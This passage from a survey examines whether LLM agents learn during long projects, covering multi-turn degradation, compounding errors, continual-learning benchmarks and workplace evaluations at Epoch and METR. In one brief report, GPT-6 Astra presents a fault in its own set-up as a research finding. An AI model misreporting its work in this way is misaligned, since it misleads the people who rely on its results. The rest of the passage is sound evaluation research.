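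The same run shows an over-reaction to the latest observation, since one slightly lower score overturned the forecast. Models can over-react to people too. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that presenting possible answers one after another, instead of all at once, lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 16.8 for GPT-4o, but only 2.3 for the newer GPT-5.2. Larger models could usually defend a correct answer in medical conversations, but they were worse at continuing to decline to answer when a user suggested one wrong answer after another.

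### Errors that lead to more errors

People usually get better at a task as they repeat it, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models can get worse. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Each turn took one lookup and one addition. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns.

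If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, its chance of a perfect run falls to s after this many steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, half of all runs contain an error after 69 steps. With p = 0.999, this takes 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy allows much longer tasks. But this calculation assumes that p stays constant, and in the experiment p fell as the run went on.

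To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They judged each new answer by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't count against it again. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at that turn, but adding errors still made them less accurate. The proposed cause is that models learn to write likely continuations, so they tend to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

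The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when all their earlier answers were wrong. They didn't refer back to those answers, and reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Most agents now reason before they act, so the effect is probably much weaker now.

Errors still cluster in real work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs using models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and other families. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

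These numbers don't prove that the agents were imitating their own mistakes. Hard tasks produce more errors at every step, and one wrong edit can make the next command fail. The controlled experiment rules out such explanations, but it used a toy task.

### Instructions that arrive over several turns

Clients rarely explain everything they want on the first day. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects models' performance by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then says that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, then that he wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. In the last message, the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the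 answer five hours.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model got it all at once. Putting the reworded pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording wasn't the main problem. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often do the task but sometimes committed to an early guess and built on it. They also paid most attention to the first and last messages and tended to neglect those in the middle.

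The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The models could later treat these assumptions as things the user had said.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with newer models.

| Model | Points lost when instructions arrive in pieces |
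|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o did. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o lost an average of about 28 points in the original and 19 in the repeat, which suggests that the later set-up was easier.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) found smaller losses when models could search a collection of documents. The average score of ten models fell by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far. Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.7, although Gemma's results varied nearly twice as much from run to run. The effect has therefore shrunk but not disappeared, at least in models up to GPT-5.6. Neither test included GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

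Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that these losses come from misunderstanding what the user wants rather than from a lack of ability. That would fit the good scores in the best runs, and it would mean the shop agent could avoid some mistakes by asking the client a question before it starts building.

### Correct feedback that agents only partly use

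Even when feedback is correct, models often don't use all of it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) ruled out overconfidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not find the mechanism.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) offers an explanation for why very small models repeat failed tool calls. When a call fails, the harness normally adds both the call and the error message to the context. With four possible actions, the probability of choosing the action that failed rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, to separate the effect of seeing the call from the effect of learning that it had failed. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the increase. The models were copying the call from their context, and the error message was not enough to prevent this.

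These models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the models companies use for long projects. In larger agents, the type of feedback seems to matter most. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When the mistake produced no visible error, they caught it about one time in seven.

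Software agents' own reasoning missed 76% of their mistakes, but they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents operating a computer usually noticed their mistakes but succeeded only 19% of the time because they had no comparable way to check a repair. The shop agent could face both situations in one project. It can run a test and learn within seconds that the payment code is broken, but it can't find out that the client dislikes the new checkout page until the client sees it.

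Better models won't necessarily solve this by checking their own work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at fixing.

### Code that becomes harder to extend

Some mistakes produce no error message for weeks. A programmer who writes clumsy code on Monday finds out on Friday, when a new feature doesn't fit. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents cope with this. Each of its 36 problems starts with a small program and adds requirements in several stages, so the agent has to keep extending its own code. The agent starts each stage in a new session, with the code but no record of the previous conversation.

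To measure how much of a program's complexity has piled up in a few functions, they give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the function, and SLOC is the function's number of lines of code. *Erosion* is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is five functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, they add 100, so the program's erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

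Erosion rose in 77% of agents' attempts. In one of these, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one shared helper function would have been enough. No agent met every requirement of any problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages and the tests of core features at 66.8%. The first measure is harsh because an early bug can cause failures at every later stage.

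Average erosion was 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 human-written repositories, and it rose in 53% of those repositories. The comparison probably overstates how much better people do, because the human projects may have had reviewers and existing designs to follow, and one of their changes may be much smaller than a whole new stage. Among OpenAI's models, erosion fell from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, while among Anthropic's it rose from 70% for Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7. Models have improved less consistently at code quality than at passing tests.

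In a March 2026 METR study of the same gap, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. As a baseline, they also reviewed human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. Some rejected patches had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

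The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after reviewers comment on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study measures the quality of first drafts by models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and doesn't test how well an agent would use a maintainer's comments.

### What reduces these failures

Because old mistakes can mislead a model, one remedy is to remove them. In the running-total test, models lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the latest turns in the context, but that task requires only the last total. Li and colleagues tried something similar in conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." On tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. Successes were more common to begin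 with, so the net gain was only 108 out of 1,924 conversations. Replacing the replies helped a lot with tool calls but made coding worse, probably because the deleted replies contained useful drafts.

A completely fresh start can also bring back the original mistake. In Gumaan's tests, deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most likely action will pick the same one in the same context. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Carlini's compiler agents kept lists of failed approaches, which work in much the same way.

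Other remedies repeat the user's instructions or add a separate reviewer. The table gives success rates, and the first two rows use GPT-4o.

| Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restating all instructions at the end | 59.1% | 76.6% |
| Repeating earlier instructions at every turn | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Reviewer chooses among runs, Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| Reviewer chooses among runs, SWE-bench | 75.6% | 78.0% |
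| Reviewer chooses among runs, BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Laban and colleagues point out that the first remedy is unrealistic because nobody knows which message will be the last. GPT-4o scored 93% when it had the full instructions from the start, and neither form of repetition brought it close to that score. Restating did eliminate the loss entirely for some of the search systems Handa and Azad tested.

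The reviewer in the last three rows is Scout, a model with 4 billion weights that Rahman and colleagues trained to find wrong steps. The best of six general-purpose models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. Scout's gains came from choosing among several complete attempts, about five per task on Terminal-Bench. Making that many attempts is practical for a one-hour task but much less so for a four-week project, where a reviewer would be more useful if it caught the mistake on the day it happened.

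Asking a model to review its own work takes fewer resources but is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner than they did without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Training has produced the largest gains on multi-turn instructions. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used a form of self-distillation in which the teacher gets the whole instruction at once and the student gets it in pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion weights then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. A developer can do this training before release, so an agent could become better at using a client's corrections without changing its weights during the project.

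## Measuring whether agents learn during a task

Training an agent to use corrections better should raise its scores, but a high score doesn't show that it learned anything on the job. Suppose two agents each try to fix 20 bugs in the shop's code. Agent A fixes 16, eight in each half of the list. Agent B fixes 10, two in the first half and eight in the second. A has the higher score, but only B did better in the second half, and that may be because the later bugs were easier rather than because B learned.

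### What a test needs

Putting existing test questions in a row doesn't solve this problem. Asawa gives the example of AIME, an American maths competition for school pupils, where solving one problem needn't help an agent with the next. Memory tests such as LOCOMO don't show whether an agent does its next job better. According to *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), most of them check whether an agent can retrieve and reason about information in long conversations or documents.

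Asawa and colleagues wrote new tasks for Continual Learning Bench and accepted only those that met four conditions. The agent has to start well below the best possible score, and the knowledge it lacks must be something training couldn't have supplied. The items in a task must also share some hidden structure, such as the layout of an unfamiliar database, and the work must produce feedback about that structure, such as error messages or test results.

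The test then needs a control. The same agent does the task twice, once keeping its history and once starting afresh on every item. The gain on item t is:

gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(without history)

Here r is the score. If an item is unusually easy or hard for this agent, that affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

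normalised gain = (with history − without history) / (maximum − without history)

If an agent's average score is 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, on a task with a maximum score of 1, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. Education researchers have used the same ratio to compare physics courses.

The ratio is too sensitive to small changes in score when the starting score is near the maximum. An agent that rises from 0.90 to 0.925 also gets 25%, and one that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 gets −100%. This is another reason to use tasks on which agents score low at first.

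### Six tasks with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench has 301 items in six tasks. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

| Task | Items | What the agent can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Codebase adaptation | 19 issues | How one repository works | Few steps per issue |
| Database exploration | 40 questions | Obscure table names and data formats | Few exploratory queries |
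| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which transmitters exist | An accurate list of channels |
| Cohort studies | 20 studies | How patients' survival varies between groups | Accurate survival estimates |
| Poker | 120 hands | An opponent's fixed habits | Profit |
| Sales prediction | 12 forecasts | How each store's sales grow | Accurate forecasts |

The radio task is the simplest example of why ability isn't enough. Transmitters keep their channels but go silent for long periods, so even a very capable agent can't list a silent transmitter unless it remembers earlier scans.

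The table below gives results from the paper and from Asawa and colleagues' online leaderboard as of late November 2026. "Full history" means plain in-context learning, with nothing removed unless the context window overflows. Reward measures the final quality of the work, on a scale where 0 is the score of GPT-5.4 working without any history.

| System | Gain, paper | Gain, November | Reward, paper | Cost per run |
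|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 10.2% | $50 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | 8.0% | $8 |
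| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.6% | $27 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 8.1% | −0.2% | $13 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | 8.0% | $14 |
| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | −5.6% | $15 |

Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the improvement available to it. More capable models also didn't reliably learn more. Sonnet 4.6 gained more from its history than the newer and more expensive Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the last row, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved with experience but still did worse than GPT-5.4 did with none, which is why a test should report both gain and reward.

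The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0's gain already matched the full history's in the paper, and by November it was 3.5 points higher. The notepad's gain has doubled, although ACE and Codex remain well behind. The differences among the leading systems were always uncertain, since the paper reports a margin of error of ±9.1 points for the full history with GPT-5.4. Asawa also thinks the tasks may have been too short to show the limits of in-context learning. Together, these results suggest that a full history is hard to beat when it fits in the context window.

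The leaderboard still lists the same 12 systems as the paper. It has no results for GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so its figures describe the models of early 2026.

The gains varied widely between tasks. Asawa and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 with its full history learned most in sales prediction and spectrum monitoring, and very little in cohort studies, poker and codebase adaptation. The codebase result matters most for the argument about long projects, because in the telecommunications study described earlier, programmers' productivity rose most with experience of the system they were changing. Sonnet 4.6 worked through 19 issues in one repository and hardly became more efficient. It may find its way around code so quickly that remembering the layout saves few steps, or it may have failed to use what it remembered. The gain alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

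On another task, every system scored about 19.8 points without its history. With experience, GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 when it kept everything and 19.8 with ACE. Both systems had about the same starting score, so the difference came from how they handled experience.

### Stability and plasticity

Some of the tasks change partway through, for example when a migration renames the database's tables. Asawa and colleagues use these changes to divide gain into two parts. *Stability* is the gain on the first item after a change, when the agent can rely only on what it learned before. *Plasticity* is the gain on later items, when it can also learn from the new conditions.

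Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the systems that kept their full history adapted best. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE had almost no stability. Nearly all of their gain came from experiencing the same conditions repeatedly, and they lost it when the conditions changed.

A low stability score doesn't always indicate a fault in the agent. If a migration renamed every table, even a perfect learner would gain little on the next question. The score also depends on very few items, because it uses only the first item after each change.

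*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) measures stability more fully, in agents that revise their own harness. It tests for *forgetting*, which is worse performance on kinds of task the agent has already practised, and *interference*, which is worse performance on kinds it hasn't reached yet. For example, a rule the shop agent wrote for refunds might cause interference if the agent later applied it to subscriptions. The order of tasks matters too, so *PATH-Bench* (2026) builds some sequences in which the earlier tasks should mostly help with a later one and others in which they should mostly hinder it.

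### Ladders of linked assignments

*Continual Learning Exam*, which includes the chip team's project, looks more like a real job. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles, and each task is a series of five assignments, called levels. Agents keep their memories and skills from one task to the next. They have to pass each level to reach the next, and passing requires work that satisfies every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average.

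Claude Code with Opus 5 did best of the 17 systems, passing 42.2% of levels with one submission at each. In a second run, the agent could revise a failed submission once, after the grader named the general area where it fell short. Opus 5 then passed 47.7% of levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders.

These results don't establish that agents learn badly, because an agent that never learned or forgot anything could produce them. If such an agent had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would complete 0.75⁵, or 23.7%, of the ladders. It would pass 45.8% of all levels, because each failure also forfeits the levels above. Both figures are close to what Opus 5 achieved.

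Opus 5's chance of passing a level, once it had reached that level, didn't fall steadily either:

| Level | Ladders on which Opus 5 passed this level | Pass rate among ladders that reached it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85.8% | 86% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 66% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 69% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 85% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 70% |

Later levels are meant to be harder, so experience may have made up for the added difficulty. But the ladders on which Opus 5 reached level 5 probably suited it from the start. The test therefore measures how well agents do linked professional work but doesn't separate learning from ability.

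The effect of feedback is just as hard to interpret. The chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 points, but this gain combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt. One system did 1.3 points worse, which suggests that results vary somewhat from run to run. Sonnet 5 improved by 13.2 points, far more than Opus 5, but used more than twice as many tokens.

The harness affected the results. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses for general-purpose agents. With revision allowed, they averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better handling of experience could explain some of this gap, but so could better tools or instructions.

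Running the agents again with their memories reset before each ladder would measure what they carry from one ladder to the next. Learning within a ladder needs a different control, because later levels build on files from earlier ones. The benchmark can supply those files and start an agent at any level, so a fresh agent could begin at level 4 with the files it needs. Comparing its score with that of an agent that worked through the first three levels would show how much that agent learned from them. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) similarly has separate tests for corrections within a task, files left in the workspace, and later learning updates.

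### Puzzles, worked examples and games

Two other benchmarks test learning in more artificial settings, which make it easier to control what the agent has seen. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final test the same and varies the experience that comes before it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains the design of the unfamiliar games that GPT-6 Astra mastered.

| Test | Experience | Comparison | Result |
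|---|---|---|---|
| AhaBench puzzles | Six solved mysteries, then a new one | The same mystery without the other six | Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 12.6 points out of 100, while four other models' changes could be chance |
| AhaBench computations | A worked example, then a new input | The same input after an example with only the answer | The explanation and code raised accuracy by 32 to 90 points |
| AhaBench business | A simulated year of running vending machines | No fresh start | Three of ten models averaged profits above $2,400 |
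| ARC-AGI-3 | A game with unknown rules, over several levels | The number of actions people needed | The best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November |

In the puzzles, an agent hears part of a strange story and asks up to 20 questions to find out what happened. Each story has a different answer, so the agent can carry over only a better way of asking questions. Qwen rose from 24.5 to 37.1 points, a normalised gain of about 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished higher but gained only 2.8 points, so the best solver again wasn't the best learner. All these estimates are rather uncertain because there were only seven stories.

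In the computation test, Qwen solved 94% of new inputs after it was given an explanation and code, compared with 6% when it had seen only the example's answer. Much of the 94% may come from adapting the code, which is easier than working out a method. Still, the result suggests that an agent will learn far more from a client who explains a correction than from one who only gives the right result.

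ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent learns. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. If people typically need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score on that level is:

score = (h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The benchmark caps the reward for beating the human figure. That figure is less representative than it may seem because only ten people tried each game, a game could qualify even if only two of them finished it, and the figure for each level leaves out people who didn't complete that level.

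Part of the jump in scores since March comes from changes to the harness, not the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction when the history gets long. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. The weights were the same, so the 36-point difference came from how the harness preserved the model's earlier work.

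OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same changes tripled GPT-5.6's scores. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also depended on the richer harness. The 7.8% usually quoted for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the standard harness, so comparing it with Astra's 99.9% exaggerates how much the model improved. Even so, ARC Prize's *Results* lists recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%, whereas every model tested in March scored below 1%.

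These agents learned the games without any change to their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports the same for a much smaller system running on a single graphics card. The system recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard. These results are good evidence that context and notes are enough for learning a small, orderly world. But a player can finish most of these games in minutes, and every action gets an immediate and reliable response.

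That quick response may also explain why agents seem less likely to keep mistaken early beliefs here than in Continual Learning Bench, where they often did. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. The players corrected 11 of the 15 wrong conclusions they voiced (73%), and agents in successful games corrected 451 of 593 (76%). All the human records also come from successful games, so neither figure includes people or agents that kept a false belief and lost.

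### What people and agents gain from more time

Someone who learns during a project should get more out of one long attempt than out of several short ones that each start from scratch. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared human experts and agents on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, giving them different amounts of time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

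People therefore gained more from extra time than the agents of 2024 did, but not all of that gain came from learning. METR spread the longer budgets over separate attempts and kept the best result. The experts' 32 hours consisted of eight-hour attempts, so only their progress within each attempt could reflect learning on the job.

A long run can be judged against several shorter attempts that take the same total time. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem in two hours. Four fresh attempts give it a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁴). If a test can identify the successful attempt, a single eight-hour run must succeed more than 59% of the time for continuing to be better than starting again.

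GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a newcomer about a week, so agents no longer stall after a few hours when the goal is clear. Results are worse when the work is open-ended. R&D World describes six-day runs in which research agents had budgets of $3,000. The agents reviewed literature, ran experiments and wrote papers competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments, and reviewers recommended rejecting the papers. There were no shorter runs for comparison, so the results don't show whether the last three days added anything.

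More thinking can partly make up for poor memory. ARC Prize found that raising Astra's reasoning setting from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. With the harness that kept its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may have to use the extra thinking to redo it.

AhaBench's vending business covers the longest simulated period, but a model's final balance is weak evidence of when it learned to run the business. In a version without unexpected incidents, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished the year with a profit of $495. Cheng and colleagues also averaged its cumulative profit over every day of the year and got −$10, because it spent much of the year recovering from early losses. The late recovery could reflect learning, but there was no comparison run in which the agent had no history.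 The agent also saw at most eight summaries of recent events at each decision, so most of its experience could affect later decisions only through the state of the business.

### What nobody has measured

Most of these tests are short. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 items. In the longest run in *Continual Learning Exam*, Gemini 3.7 Flash was active for 102 hours, but that run consisted of 120 unrelated ladders, and the agent got new files and a new role at the start of each one.

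Hardly any of the tests include learning curves for people. Specialists confirmed that the tasks in Continual Learning Bench are learnable, but the maximum score comes from a formula, and no published figure shows how close a person would get to it. The benchmark's organisers are still calibrating human performance on some of the tasks. Until they finish, it is unclear whether a gain of 25% is far below what people achieve or close to it.

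Continual Learning Bench also doesn't test whether agents learn what an individual user prefers and needs. Asawa would like to test this, but he doubts that current models can imitate users well enough. Real clients could take part instead, but that would cost much more. None of the systems tested so far updates its weights, so the benchmark's results apply only to learning through context and memory.

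None of these benchmarks follows one project through a month of human work. A test that did could give the same four-week project to human newcomers and to two copies of an agent. One copy would lose its notes and history every Monday but keep the project's files. The difference between the two copies' results would show how much the agent gained from keeping its notes and history, and the newcomers' weekly output would show how much people learn over the same period. Paying ten newcomers $100 an hour for 160 hours each would cost $160,000 per project.

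## When missing learning limits an agent, and for how long

Until someone funds that month-long comparison, the closest evidence comes from organisations that have tested agents on their own staff's work. In November 2026, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. These failures would support Patel's argument if they happened because the agents hadn't learned how Epoch works.

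### What went wrong at Epoch

An October round of the same test, with slightly older models, gives more detail about the failures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data-centre research and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

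Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would reject this work or send it back if an employee submitted it.

The table traces two failures from Epoch's evaluation and two from another evaluation. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and on a more open-ended research task.

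| Failure | What the agent had | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low, so 22% of its experiment's runs gave no answer, and reported this as a finding about the models | The results of every run | Poor research judgement |
| Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a chart | Many examples of Epoch's style | Failure to infer preferences from examples |
| Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions | The instructions | Poor understanding of the task |
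| Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success | The information it needed to choose better ones | Poor research judgement |

Missing context wasn't the main cause of any of these failures. More time at Epoch might not have prevented the token-limit mistake either, because anyone hired to run experiments should already know to check whether the runs finished.

The cluttered chart is more plausibly due to missing learning. A new designer might also misjudge the house style at first, then improve after a colleague's comments. Epoch's agents got no comments, so we can't tell from this test whether they would have improved.

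Epoch also supplied context that many companies wouldn't think to collect, which made failures from missing context less likely. It dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step, so the 65% excludes some work that agents already do well.

Freelance projects are a second test, because a freelancer usually knows little about a new client. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on such projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, partly because of a better harness.

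Agents therefore still fail on most projects that need little knowledge of the client. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, about 46% of the early failures came from work below a professional standard, and another 36% from incomplete or malformed files. Many of the projects involve video, architecture or 3D design, so the index is weaker evidence about programming or research.

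### Week-long projects that succeeded

Mythos 5 spent more than a week on Anthropic's genomics project. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Mythos 5 worked largely on its own to assemble data on millions of cells from 138 animal species. It then designed and trained a smaller model to identify cells that do the same job in distantly related animals.

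This must have involved some learning, since nobody could know at the start which design would work best. But Mythos 5 could train a candidate and measure its accuracy to see whether a change had helped. Much of what it discovered could also stay in the project's files, as cleaned data, code and the smaller model's weights.

Mythos 5 also used specialist software to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, without human help. It picked the binding sites, ran the software, fixed errors and produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 targets. In Anthropic's test, it matched or beat experienced human operators.

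Fable 5's migration work on Stripe's codebase is weaker evidence about learning, because migrations often repeat similar changes in thousands of places. METR would count that as a short task done many times.

Anthropic chose these examples, but the successes still show that a task's length alone doesn't stop an agent. Claude models completed a week of genomics research but couldn't design one good chart for Epoch. The genomics project had a measurable goal, whereas the chart had to satisfy a designer.

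### Which weakness matters first

In the comments on Patel's essay in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt said he thought most useful tasks were limited by something other than on-the-job learning. In software, he said, agents couldn't yet match people given three hours, usually because the agents were easily confused or bad at working independently.

In a simple model, an agent succeeds at a project when it both avoids ordinary mistakes throughout and learns and uses everything the project requires. If these are independent and have probabilities a and b, the agent's chance of success is a × b.

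| Agent | a | b | Chance of success | With perfect learning | With no ordinary mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.70 | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.70 | 67% | 95% | 70% |

Better learning helps the strong agent, which lacks little else, but hardly helps the weak one. Greenblatt seems to have been right about 2025, because agents have since gone from struggling with three-hour tasks to finishing some week-long ones with their weights frozen. His argument is less reassuring now, because as that progress makes ordinary mistakes rarer, missing learning could cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

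The evidence from Epoch and the freelance projects suggests that agents are still closer to the first row on open-ended work, but they may be approaching the second on well-specified software projects. The two chances aren't fully independent, because a more capable model may also take better notes and use them more sensibly.

### Learning less from each experience

Greenblatt also disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do the same with feedback from colleagues or its own assessment of its work. In his view, models do this worse than people because they judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for a favourable judgement, and because they learn less from each example.

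An agent's assessment of its own work can be wrong. In an experiment at Epoch, for example, GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own set-up for an important result. Training Astra on that assessment would have reinforced the mistake.

The amount a learner gains from each example is its *sample efficiency*. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and he expected companies to soon train models with 10²⁷, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. He argued that if models could learn as efficiently as the best people with the same amount of computation, they would quickly become vastly superhuman. Either models learn less from each experience than people do, or they would need far more computation to learn as much.

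Greenblatt expects companies to make up for AI's weaker learning with scale. They can build many practice environments, use extra computation where feedback is rare, and train on far more data than any person sees. Every copy of the model then benefits from one round of training. He guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it matched the best human learners.

This approach works well for skills that many customers need, because developers can create plenty of practice. It works less well for learning one client's taste, because the client makes only a few comments. Still, training on thousands of other clients could teach a model what to look for in those comments, much as an experienced editor learns a new magazine's style faster than a beginner does.

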